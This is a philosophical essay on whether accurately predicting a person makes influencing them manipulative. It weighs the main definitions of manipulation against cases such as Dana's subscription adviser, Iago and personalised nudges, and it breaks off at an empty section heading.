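# Does accurate prediction of a person make influencing them manipulative?

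## Prediction, persuasion and manipulation: the question

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that most people find objectionable. Philosophers began to publish on it as a subject in its own right only in the 1970s, and they still dispute its definition. Interest has grown as companies and political campaigns have begun to use detailed records of individuals to decide what to show them. When a person or system (the influencer) tries to affect someone else's choice, foreseeing how that person (the target) will react lets the influencer pick the words that will work. Does that foresight turn persuasion into manipulation, or does the fault lie in how the influencer uses it?

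*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates persuasion and coercion with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work longer hours. If she argues that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would bring in more commission, she is using rational persuasion, because she offers reasons that the team can weigh and reject. If she threatens to fire anyone who leaves early, she coerces a salesman with no other job in prospect, because she leaves him no acceptable alternative. In a further case, not in the paper, she tells him in a hurt voice that she had thought he, of all people, cared about the team. He stays because he feels guilty, though she has given him no good reason to stay and has removed none of his options. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), lists guilt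 trips among typical manipulative tactics.

Not everything between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. People smile at a clerk or dress smartly for a job interview to create an impression that no argument supports. Cohen (2025) points out in *An Elusive Concept* that nobody normally calls this manipulative. Manipulation must have some further feature, and theorists disagree about what it is. Some say that the influence is hidden, others that it tricks the target into a mistake or puts pressure on them.

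### What "predicting someone" can mean

A company may be able to predict what its customers will do if left alone without knowing how to influence them. Ascarza (2018) showed this difference in *Retention Futility*. Firms commonly try to keep customers by sending an offer to those most likely to leave. Ascarza ran field experiments with two firms: a membership organisation in North America, which added a gift to its renewal letter, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East, which texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. The best customers to approach were those most sensitive to the offer, who were not necessarily those at highest risk of leaving.

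To know that, a firm needs a response model, an estimate of what the target would do after each message or arrangement the influencer could choose, including sending nothing. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* (2023) describes how a firm would build one. The firm first takes a random sample of customers and sends the offer to only some of them. It then estimates how the offer's effect varies with what it knows of people's history and circumstances, and uses the result to choose recipients among the remaining customers. Choosing people by their sensitivity to the offer instead of their risk of leaving lowered the rate of leaving by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave drove more of them away.

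A well-meant attempt to influence people can backfire if it rests on a poor prediction of how they will respond. *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* reports a field experiment in which a firm tried to retain customers by encouraging them to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of a control group. The data fitted two explanations: the campaign overcame customers' inertia, and it made those who might leave notice their past usage.

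Having a response model is still different from using it to choose a message. A man may know that his sister would lend him money if he cried, and ask her without crying. Ascarza's method does use the model to choose, but only to choose who gets the offer, not how the offer is worded. Few people will find a free gift in a renewal letter manipulative.

Most critics of prediction have a narrower fear, that someone will choose a message because it works through a vulnerability, meaning a feature of a person's thinking, emotions or situation that lets others move them by something other than good reasons. Susser and colleagues discuss a 2017 newspaper report about a leaked Facebook document, which described how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt "stressed" or a "failure". (Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the feature was meant for targeting advertisements.)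 Cohen's later chapter *Manipulation* (2025) lists "getting into the target's head" and "exploiting psychological vulnerability" as separate criteria, among ten of which he thinks none is necessary. He seems right to separate them, because one can get into people's heads to find out what is worrying them without exploiting it.

### Dana and her adviser

To distinguish these meanings, suppose Dana is deciding whether to cancel her subscription to an online language course. An adviser who knows her well wants her to keep it and can send her one message.

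Message A states a relevant fact: Dana can pause the course without losing her place. Message B answers her actual objection by explaining how to switch off the recorded drills. Dana tells people that the course costs too much, but the adviser knows that she gave up because she hates the drills. Message C falsely warns her that her discount ends tonight. The adviser sends it late in the evening, when Dana is tired after a long shift and tends to agree to whatever will end the conversation.

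The adviser could be a friend, an employee of the company or a piece of software that has learned from Dana's past replies. In each case the adviser may foresee her response to A, B and C equally well, but only C depends on a vulnerability. The adviser writes to her because of a forecast that she is about to cancel. The same response model covers all the messages, and an adviser who cares only about keeping her will send whichever one the model ranks highest.

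Yet C does not require the most knowledge of Dana. A false deadline might work on almost any tired customer, and the adviser needs to know little more than her working hours to time it. B requires actually knowing her, since a stranger would have answered the complaint about the price. If influence simply became more manipulative the more it drew on knowledge of the target, B should seem worse than C, and it plainly doesn't.

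### Necessary, sufficient or aggravating

The claim that prediction matters to manipulation could mean that accurate prediction is necessary for manipulation (nobody manipulates without it), that it is sufficient (anyone who predicts accurately and acts on the prediction manipulates), or that it is aggravating (manipulation is worse when the manipulator predicts well). These claims are independent enough to need separate tests.

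A manipulator who predicts badly would count against necessity. Such people seem easy to find. A husband might nag, sulk and flatter by turns because he has no idea what will move his wife. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, bring up propaganda, which plays on the fear or anger of whole crowds and has often made no attempt to fit the individual. Defenders of necessity can reply that the husband tries to manipulate but fails, and that the propagandist does predict, but only about the crowd. A counterexample that meets the first reply should have an influencer who misreads the target but still succeeds. The second reply relies on a looser sense of "prediction", and the looser the sense, the emptier the claim becomes, because anyone who argues with you also expects that arguing might help.

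A counterexample to sufficiency needs an influencer who predicts accurately, chooses what to say on that basis, and does not manipulate. Good teachers, doctors and friends appear to do this every day. A teacher knows which example will get through to a particular pupil. A doctor knows that one patient wants the mechanism explained and that another wants to hear what the doctor would do herself. Jongepier and Klenk give the example of directing a friend along a particular route because it passes a flea market the friend would enjoy. But accuracy comes in degrees, and a defender of sufficiency may reply that the people in these cases only guess, and that influence becomes manipulative once prediction is more than guesswork. Everyday cases cannot refute that reply, because nobody in them predicts perfectly.

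Looking only at whether the influencer's arguments are good does not help either. Cohen discusses a story by the philosopher Moti Gorin about two cousins, James and Jacques. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. James, who stands to inherit from him, finds the strongest arguments for atheism and presents them. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and takes his own life. Jacques reasons as he should throughout, yet James has manipulated him. We cannot tell from the story what makes the influence manipulative, because several things are wrong at once. James foresaw the response and chose the arguments because of it, which seems to support sufficiency, but he also wanted his cousin dead and had a motive he could hardly have admitted.

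The aggravating claim has the most immediate appeal, and Jongepier and Klenk accept a version of it. They call personalisation, the adjustment of content to an individual, an "aggravating factor" because the better someone knows us, the more their advice and warnings affect us. They use "aggravating" broadly. It can mean that manipulation becomes more effective, that its results or its moral character become worse, or that people find it harder to avoid or contest. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a better response model might make the lie in message C more likely to keep Dana subscribed without making the lie itself any worse. The claim can be challenged in at least two ways. One is to find a pair of cases that differ only in how well the influencer predicts, where the better prediction makes nothing worse. The other, which bears only on effectiveness, is to find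 that tailored messages influence people no more than general ones. Jongepier and Klenk are wary about effectiveness too. They note that firms selling psychological profiling have every reason to boast about how well it works, and that researchers have found its effects difficult to measure.

### Manipulative and wrong

Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the identification question and the evaluation question, and illustrates the difference with an example. Tonya has decided of her own accord to leave an abusive partner but now feels drawn to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Irving plausibly does nothing wrong on balance. It is also plausible that it would have been better to find another way, in which case his manipulation still counts against what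 he did, but not enough to make it wrong on balance. Philosophers call such a wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it.

Manipulation can be both benevolent and well informed. In an example of Cohen's, Michael advises Rachel to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree. He gives the advice because it is excellent, and he plans to follow it himself. But he has noticed that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps a straight face and a flat voice to stop her suspecting that he has the same plan. Cohen judges that Michael acts manipulatively. Michael's prediction matters, because without it he would have had no reason to hide his plan. But if he had told Rachel about his plan and asked her not to let it put her off, he would have predicted her just as well and acted on the prediction without manipulating her. The case suggests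 that the concealment, more than the prediction, is what makes his influence manipulative.

Susser and colleagues reach a similar verdict about a case in which your friends hear that you are planning an evening of martinis. They know that you worry about your weight, and you agree that you shouldn't drink. Without telling you their plan, they post articles on the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because the influence is hidden, so you cannot take account of it. By that standard, even message A could be manipulative if the adviser planted the fact where Dana would seem to come across it by chance. Theorists who define manipulation as tricking someone into a mistake could disagree, since Dana would be making no mistake.

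An influencer can also do wrong without manipulating. If the adviser learned about the recorded drills by reading Dana's private letters and then sent message B, reading the letters would be wrong, but B would still be an honest answer to her objection. Many complaints about prediction are about how somebody got the knowledge. They may be entirely justified without affecting any of the three claims.

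### What could count as evidence

Definitions of manipulation bear most directly on whether accurate prediction is necessary or sufficient for it. If nobody could manipulate without predicting accurately, a sound definition ought to contain or imply that condition. But no definition is generally accepted, and counterexamples may not settle which are wrong. Cohen expects any account of a social phenomenon to be somewhat vague, and so does not treat a counterexample as a refutation. Jongepier and Klenk also question the cases used to test definitions, because these rest on the intuitions of philosophers from a narrow range of societies. Surveys of laypeople would widen the range, but it is unclear how much their answers would reveal about what manipulation is. A conclusion that holds under several rival definitions therefore deserves more trust than one that follows from only one.

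Limiting cases make the prediction perfectly accurate and change nothing else. Unlike the story of Jacques, they can separate foresight from the lies, tiredness and ulterior motives that come with it in ordinary life. But they require readers to judge situations that nobody has ever been in.

Experiments, unlike thought experiments, can measure how much a response model changes what people do. Ascarza measured this for gifts and phone credit. Such results are relevant to the aggravating claim where it concerns effectiveness. They do not by themselves show whether anyone was manipulated, because the data look the same whether message B or message C led Dana to keep her subscription.

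That requires someone to look at the messages, which means observing systems in use. Noggle's entry describes an algorithm that tries variations of a platform's content and notifications and keeps those that increase a targeted behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on the platform. Such a program could arrive at message C even if nobody intended it to deceive a tired customer.

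## What definitions of manipulation say about knowing the target

None of the main definitions of manipulation requires the influencer to predict the target accurately. A few mention a belief about the target, but the belief may be false. Most of the others describe something that is easier to do to a person one knows well but can be done without that knowledge.

### Bypassing reason

Philosophers often say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means that it changes what people do without any input from their deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a subliminal message, "Drink Coke", that works as well as popular accounts suppose (real ones almost certainly don't). Such a message would clearly be manipulative, and it would require no knowledge of anyone in particular, since the same flash on a cinema screen would influence the whole audience.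 But hardly any other influence would count as manipulation on this literal reading. It excludes the most ordinary tactics, such as nagging and guilt trips, because people who give in to them have deliberated, however badly. Susser and colleagues spell out the idea differently, defining manipulation as hidden influence.

Eric Cave describes a form of bypassing that may require more insight, which he calls motive manipulation. The influencer works on motives that the target is not conscious of. Suppose Dana took up her language course because, without realising it, she wants to outdo her sister, and the adviser casually mentions that the sister is doing well in hers. To plan that remark, the adviser must understand Dana's motives better than she does. But Cave's account also covers crude conditioning, which doesn't require such insight. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) retells a story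 about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. The students only needed to know that he liked an audience. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works on unconscious motives, and sulking and peer pressure suggest that some doesn't.

Joseph Raz describes manipulation more loosely, as something that "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This fits message C, whose false deadline distorts Dana's decision without removing either of her options. But the description is far too broad if every non-rational influence perverts a decision. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs would then be manipulative, and so would asking a bully to imagine how his victim feels. Cohen adds another example, a friendly pat on the shoulder for a colleague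 who is having a hard time.

Cohen also quotes Till Grüne-Yanoff's version of the bypassing view, which does mention knowledge. It holds that certain policies are manipulative because they bypass people's reasoning and work "through knowledge of the biases to which they are susceptible". But a doctor who knows that patients react differently to survival rates and death rates may use that knowledge to give both figures, so that neither misleads.

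### Making the target reason worse

Jason Hanna's narrower view is that manipulation, or at least some types of it, involves intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. On this view, pictures of diseased lungs are not manipulative if they lead smokers to take a real danger as seriously as it deserves. Massimo Renzo (2025) thinks that manipulators use people's reasoning rather than bypass it. By his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, to make those people fall short. People can fall short even when they do the right thing, if they do it for the wrong reason.

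Message C fits Renzo's account well, even if we ignore Dana's tiredness. She believes that her discount ends tonight, so it is sensible for her to decide tonight. The adviser's plan depends on her good sense, so the adviser must have some idea of how she will reason. That idea can be very rough, such as that people dislike losing discounts. It can even be wrong, because Renzo's definition requires an intention, and people can intend to lead someone astray even when their forecast of that person's behavior is very poor.

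Renzo's account has more difficulty with targets who reason well. Jacques, whose cousin James argued him out of his faith and so into suicide, responded perfectly to the reasons he thought he had. He may also have had excellent reasons to live that he could not see. James made him respond less well to reasons only if those unseen reasons count, and the encyclopedia entry criticizes accounts of this type for not specifying which sense of "reason" they intend.

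That reply also fails in another of Cohen's cases. Gabby is indifferent between options A and D, and Daphne stands to gain a great deal if Gabby picks D. Daphne explains the advantages of B, and Gabby settles on it. C then begins to look sensible to Gabby, Daphne argues for it, and Gabby moves easily from C to D. Daphne's arguments are reasonable throughout, and Gabby never minded D, so her reasoning never gets worse. Cohen still judges that Daphne has manipulated her.

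Daphne's foresight seems to matter here. If she had recommended B simply because she liked it, and only later come to favour C and D, nobody would accuse her of manipulation. But she could also have told Gabby at the start that she hoped Gabby would end up at D and expected D to look more attractive from C. It would be odd to call that manipulative, even if her forecast were just as good. The manoeuvre may require foresight, but Daphne's secrecy seems to be what makes it objectionable.

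### Trickery and mistakes

In his 1996 paper, Noggle compares manipulation to adjusting another person's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person away from these ideals as he himself sees them, just as someone lies when he asserts what he himself believes to be false.

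In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are arguing over whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack knows that Jill is afraid of losing her job, and he brings it up so that anxiety will make her give in. Even if he says nothing false, he manipulates her by drawing her attention to something irrelevant to the decision.

Claudia Mills and Anne Barnhill define manipulation similarly. For Mills, the manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing they are bad. For Barnhill, manipulation makes the target fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically not in the target's interest, or probably not in the circumstances.

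A strength of Noggle's definition is that it does not condemn techniques in themselves. A speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail may be playing on a listener's feelings, or may be trying to get him to take their suffering as seriously as it deserves. Whether the speaker is manipulating him depends on what the speaker thinks the listener ought to feel. The definition also implies, which some find hard to accept, that a racist who sincerely tries to spread his fears does not manipulate, however wrong he may be in other ways, because he thinks the fears are appropriate. Hanna avoids this implication by judging the target's state against an objective standard.

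Noggle's account of manipulation depends on what the influencer believes about the target. To tell whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, we would have to find out how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Smith could be wrong on all three points and still act manipulatively, because Noggle defines manipulative action as a kind of attempt. Accurate beliefs don't make influence manipulative either, since an honest adviser could be right on all three points.

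Manipulation can nevertheless depend entirely on detailed knowledge of the target that a stranger would lack. In a footnote, Noggle describes two rivals at dinner with the person whose affection they both want. One mentions a new finding in chemistry, the other's field. The chemist may even be grateful for the news, but his rival shares it knowing that he will brood on it aloud all evening and annoy the person he hopes to charm.

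Cohen argues that manipulators need not lead anyone astray. He imagines a beggar who watches a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop. The father often gives to charity, but he prefers giving to organisations rather than individuals and would not have stopped in the street. The beggar asks him for money when his hand is already in his pocket and his children are watching. The father gives, acting on his own values. In Cohen's view, the beggar has manipulated him by accurately predicting how he would respond. This verdict is open to doubt, since considerate people also choose a good moment to ask.

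Suppose a passer-by asks a grumpy man whether the street leads to the market. The man knows, but he says he has no clue because he wants to avoid a conversation. On Noggle's 1996 definition this is manipulation, because the man tries to give someone a false belief. Cohen thinks it is merely a lie, because the man has paid no attention to how the passer-by's mind works, whereas a manipulator must understand enough about the target's mind to make use of it. Anyone who shares Cohen's intuition has some reason to think that manipulation requires insight into the target, though the insight can be slight and Cohen does not make it a strict condition.

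Nagging can be manipulative without trickery, because people who give in to it usually know exactly what is happening. In a 2025 book, Noggle therefore defends the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or it may be akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. A worn-out parent who buys a nagging teenager a new phone may believe nothing false about the phone and still do what he thinks he shouldn't. To bring this about, the teenager needs persistence more than insight into the parent.

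Not everyone who gives in to pressure makes a mistake, though. In Barnhill's example, two parents are discussing a camping trip when the one who wants to go asks the children whether they would like to. The children cheer, and the other parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. Cohen used this example against an earlier version of Noggle's view.

He added the case of a friend who can see that you will choose option x because it is plainly the best for you, though you always hesitate before deciding. Worried that you will miss your chance, the friend rushes and prods you until you shout that you'll take it. You have chosen well, and the forecast was right, but the friend could have acted on it instead by telling you that you always hesitate and then pick the obvious option.

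### Pressure and supposed weakness

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe one kind of manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercive. In their example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is best, but he finds her intimidating and wants to stay on good terms with her, so he agrees. This description also fits sulking and emotional blackmail, which may involve no trickery. Such pressure requires little knowledge of the target, since a doctor's displeasure would make most patients uneasy.

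Pressure cannot explain all manipulation, and most philosophers who write about manipulation do not claim that it does. Someone can mislead another person with a well-placed hint, for example, without applying any pressure. The amount of pressure also does not distinguish manipulation from coercion. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who offers you a million dollars for them because he likes to toy with people. The offer may be much harder to refuse than the threat, but only the threat is coercive.

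Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) include a belief about the target in their account of manipulation. Their manipulator deliberately puts pressure on what he "presumes to be the manipulable features" of the other person's motivation. Joel Rudinow (1978) had taken a similar approach. He first defined an attempt to manipulate as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure or by "playing on a supposed weakness", where a weakness is roughly a vulnerability. He later dropped pressure as a separate item because he decided that it is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

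Rudinow's revision explains why the same remark can be manipulative toward one person but not another, which the amount of pressure does not explain. For example, a manager tells two employees that she will be disappointed if they leave early. She may simply be frank with the first, but she says it to the second because she believes he cannot bear to disappoint anybody.

The word "supposed" puts a belief about the target into the definition but doesn't require the belief to be true. Imagine that Dana's adviser thinks Dana is vain and flatters her about her accent, with little hope that it will work. Dana is not vain, but she is lonely, and a kind word is enough to make her stay. The adviser misjudged both her character and her likely response, but still manipulated her. Those who think manipulation requires accurate prediction said that someone who predicts badly only tries to manipulate,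 but this adviser succeeds.

Kate Manne's example involves even less prediction. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she feels neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this and presumably does not consciously predict it either. Philosophers who think that manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but they cannot deny on the same grounds that the adviser who flatters Dana manipulates her.

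It is also possible to predict a person accurately without any insight into their mind. Rudinow describes a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The malingerer could predict what she would do from the rules, whatever she was like. In 1996 Noggle preferred to call this manoeuvring, and compared it to herding cattle rather than riding a horse.

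Rudinow's definition doesn't explain what deception has in common with playing on a weakness. It may also be too broad. A man who eats whatever is in front of him might ask his wife to leave out fruit instead of biscuits. She would be playing on his weakness at his request, and few people would call that manipulation.

### Cohen's cluster of features

Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept rather than defining it. The more of his ten criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case. The criteria include getting into the target's head, exploiting a vulnerability, influencing someone without transparency, doing it for one's own sake and making the target a pawn in a larger plan. Many of them come in degrees, and there is no sharp line at which manipulation begins.

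Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that a metaphor unites the cluster, because people perceive an influence as manipulation when they picture it as operating a machine. The grumpy man doesn't fit this picture because he brushes the passer-by off, whereas a manipulator would have engaged the passer-by's mind and operated it from within.

Cohen's account is the most favourable of these to the aggravating claim. An influencer with a detailed response model has got further into the target's head than one who guesses, so other things being equal the influence is more typical of manipulation. That need not make it morally worse. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) denies that seeing people through this metaphor involves the disrespect of treating them as objects. Cohen also argues, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, that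 manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature is present in every case.

The cluster account covers many acts that seem innocent, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier. It also offers no way to settle borderline cases except by considering how they strike us.

### Treating people as mechanisms

Cohen's metaphor suggests the strongest conceptual argument that prediction itself makes influence manipulative, though he does not make it. An influencer who uses a response model to work out which words will produce the desired behaviour, and then says them, is treating a person the way a mechanic treats a machine when working out which lever to pull. On this argument, treating people this way is manipulation, so influence guided by accurate prediction is manipulative whatever words are used.

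P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) distinguishes two ways of relating to other people. In ordinary life we engage with them, resenting their slights, feeling grateful for their kindness and arguing with them. But we can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see someone as a thing to manage, treat or train. We may still talk to such a person, but we are no longer really reasoning with them. Strawson thought this attitude could be appropriate towards people with severe mental disorders, and that anyone may retreat into it for a while to escape the strains of involvement.

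Someone who consults a forecast of the other person's reaction before every sentence does seem to be managing that person. Mills describes manipulators similarly, as people interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Renzo gives a Kantian version of this idea, in which the manipulator takes over the target's capacity to act for reasons and uses it for the manipulator's ends.

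However, predicting what people will do is not enough to show that you are operating them, since some people are predictable because they respond well to reasons. If you tell a sensible driver that the bridge ahead is down, you can be almost sure that she will turn round, and surer than you could be with a drunk or contrary one. You expect this because you think she will understand what you said and how it affects her journey. If she knew that the bridge had reopened that morning, you would expect her to tell you so and drive on. If predicting good reasoning were enough for manipulation, honest advisers would manipulate people more often the better those people reasoned.

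Whether influence is manipulative depends greatly on what effect the influencer predicts. Cohen describes someone who presents a valid formal proof expecting that the listener will fail to follow it, be too embarrassed to admit this, and end up confused. A second speaker might present the same proof to a mathematician, expecting her to follow it and agree. Both speakers predict correctly and choose the proof for its expected effect, but only the first manipulates the listener.

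Yet expecting someone to understand is not enough to make an influence honest. James expected Jacques to follow his arguments, and Jacques did. Krstić and Saville (2019) likewise argue in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation* that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning without interfering with it. James's attitude is objective in Strawson's sense because he does not care whether his arguments are right. If Jacques had found a flaw in one, James would have looked for another, whereas someone really reasoning with Jacques would have had to reconsider. (Gorin and Michael Klenk include related conditions in their definitions.) James would have had the same attitude even if he had been a much worse judge of Jacques.

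The objectification argument may well identify a fault in manipulators, but it does not show that the fault is accurate prediction. People can take the objective attitude and still predict very badly, like a father who tries one bribe after another on a child he has never bothered to understand.

### Iago and an honest friend

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago knows the general Othello well enough to persuade him that his wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with his lieutenant, Cassio, and then to play on his jealousy until Othello kills her. Iago often does this without lying outright. He drops hints, uses a handkerchief of Desdemona's that turns up in Cassio's possession, and calls attention to beliefs of Othello's that Iago knows are false.

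Suppose a friend knows Othello as well as Iago does and has discovered the plot. She knows that he is quick to jealousy, that hints inflame him more than plain statements do, and that he trusts what he can see. She goes to him before he has confronted Desdemona and says at once that Iago has deceived him. She brings Iago's wife, Emilia, to explain that she found the handkerchief and gave it to Iago. The friend has chosen the moment, the words and the witness because she expects them to work on Othello in particular.

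The friend's forecasts are as accurate as Iago's, but only Iago manipulates Othello. By Hanna's, Renzo's and Noggle's definitions, this is because only Iago tries to make Othello's reasoning, beliefs or feelings worse. By Rudinow's, it is because Iago deceives Othello and plays on his jealousy, which the friend takes care not to rouse. On Cohen's account, both have insight into Othello, which is one criterion for manipulation, but Iago also meets most of the others. This may seem to make the friend slightly more manipulative than a stranger who blurted out the same facts, but Cohen can reply that insight counts towards manipulation only in combination with other features. The agreement of such different definitions about this pair is good evidence that accurate prediction is not sufficient for manipulation.

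Psychologists use questionnaires to measure a trait called Machiavellianism. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the terrible weight of seeing the board*, objects that the questionnaires don't distinguish knowing how to manipulate people from being willing to do it. Othello's friend, for example, knows how but isn't willing.

Iago and the friend differ in both honesty and aims, so it helps to change the example. Suppose the friend fears that the truth will take too long to sink in, and reminds Othello how ridiculous jealous husbands look so that shame will keep him away from Desdemona until morning. Her purpose is still good and she knows no more about him than before, but she now begins to look manipulative.

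Iago's hints would have been just as manipulative if he had mistaken Othello for a placid man and expected only a quarrel. He might be less to blame for the murder, because he would not have foreseen it.

Prediction has the following role in each account:

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | Role of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Literal bypassing | It works without any deliberation | None |
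| Unconscious motives (Cave) | It engages motives the target is not conscious of | Means, not always needed |
| Perverted decision-making (Raz) | It distorts how the target decides | Means |
| Worse reasoning (Hanna, Renzo) | The influencer intends the target to respond worse to reasons | Means |
| Trickery (Noggle 1996, Mills, Barnhill) | It leads the target towards faulty beliefs, desires, emotions or reasons | Means; the influencer's expectations may be false |
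| Mistake (Noggle 2025) | It works by inducing a mistake, including akrasia | Means |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | It presses the target without coercing | None |
| Supposed weakness (Rudinow) | It deceives, or plays on a supposed weakness | A belief about the target is part of the definition, but may be false |
| Cluster (Cohen) | It resembles operating a machine | Matter of degree |

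## Nudges and online targeting: from predicting the average person to predicting one

Anyone who designs a nudge predicts behaviour. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in 2008, defined a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that alters people's behaviour "in a predictable way" without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Their best-known example is a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level because customers tend to take what they notice first.

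If acting on a prediction were enough for manipulation, every nudge would be manipulative, including a nutrition label that officials require because they expect it to make shoppers buy less sugar. Few people believe that. But a cafeteria manager who nudges customers toward fruit predicts only what they will do as a group. Suppose the number who take fruit rises from 30 in every hundred to 40. She may have won over ten people and left the rest as they were, or won over 25 and put off 15. She can't tell from her sales figures which happened, or what the woman now picking up a tray will do. Someone who thinks that accurate prediction is sufficient for manipulation can therefore accuse only influencers who predict individuals, and not the manager.

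In *Invisible Influence*, Susser asks what would change if the cafeteria were arranged differently for every person who walked in. That would be hard to do with real shelves, but websites and apps routinely vary the options and framing between users, and between visits by the same user.

One common defence of nudging is that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so she may as well choose it deliberately. This is less convincing for nudges that fit one person, because she doesn't have to find out which customers can't resist cake. Even where some influence is unavoidable, that doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway car who is bound to bump into people, and who uses this to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

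### Reflection, resistance and openness

Sunstein's own test, which Susser and colleagues discuss, is that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection. Fitting a nudge to one person can make it more or less manipulative by this test. A food-delivery app could show allergens first to a customer with a nut allergy, which would engage her judgement better than a uniform label. It could also learn that she stops reading labels after nine in the evening and show her desserts then. Some customers who see cake on a counter are in a thoughtful mood and others aren't, but an app can wait for each customer's least thoughtful moment if it can predict her individually.

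The test's weak point is the word "sufficiently". Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues object that if the influence is justified, it must have engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, so it wasn't manipulation. Sunstein could reply that "sufficiently" refers to what people are normally entitled to, even if an emergency overrides that entitlement. That seems right, but it leaves open how much reflection people are entitled to when an app influences a minor choice, such as which dessert to order.

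*Salvaging the concept of nudge* (Saghai, 2013) offers a more exact test, on which an influence preserves freedom of choice if it leaves people's options intact and they could easily refuse if they did not want to go along. Easy refusal has three conditions: the target can notice the pressure, the target can hold back the response it triggers, and nothing about the influence or the situation makes either much harder. Replying to critics, Saghai (2013) redescribed the two abilities as recognising a conflict between goals and resolving it. Message C, the false deadline that reaches Dana when she is tired, fails the third condition.

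Saghai cites psychological evidence that people monitor their own responses and notice when one clashes with their aims, but seldom scrutinise a response that feels right. A message fitted closely to Dana is likely to feel right to her. If it feels right because it suits her aims, she has nothing to resist. The danger is a message that feels right but works against her aims, which an influencer who knows her well is better placed to write.

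The test must also specify whose resistance counts. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, on whose work Saghai builds, recognised that people differ in what they can resist, but for public policy they preferred to ask what an average or reasonable person could resist. This makes sense for a cafeteria, which has one arrangement for everybody, but this standard fails when an influencer picks a message because the target is not average. A casino might have an offer that nine in ten people would delete without a thought, and send it only to the tenth. An influencer who can predict what one person will do should be judged by what that person can resist.

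Saghai acknowledges that the test does not apply when the influence creates a relevant preference that people did not have before. This is a serious gap when assessing services that may shape a user's tastes over years.

People can sometimes easily resist an influence they don't know about. De Marco and Douglas describe Liliana, whom Giovanni secretly nudges towards a chocolate pudding. She notices only that she is tempted, thinks about how one exception leads to more, and takes the salad. She could not easily have discovered Giovanni's intentions, yet she had no trouble resisting. Secrecy therefore doesn't determine how strong a nudge is, and even an open one may be overpowering.

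A separate test is whether people are told about the nudge. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, imagines a sign at the cafeteria door explaining that the manager displays healthy items prominently to help customers who want to eat well but find it difficult. Yeung thinks the sign might remove the manipulation but would probably weaken the nudge. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that these techniques "work best in the dark". However, Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, cites several later experiments in which nudges still worked when people knew about them, though he knew of none that tested continually adjusting nudges.

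A cafeteria can disclose a nudge to all its customers with one sign, but nudges tailored to individuals would each need their own disclosure. An honest disclosure might tell a person that they are being shown a picture of cake now because this is when they usually give in. Disclosing only that an algorithm chose the picture would not be enough.

### Nudges that keep adjusting

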